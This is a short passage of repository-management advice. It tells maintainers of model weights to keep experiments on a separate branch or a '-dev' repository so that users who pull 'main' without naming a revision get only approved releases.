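Users also need to be able to tell experiments from releases. If maintainers experiment on "main", every program that doesn't specify a revision will download unapproved weights. Maintainers should experiment on another branch, or in a separate repository with a name such as example-7b-dev, and put only approved releases on "main".
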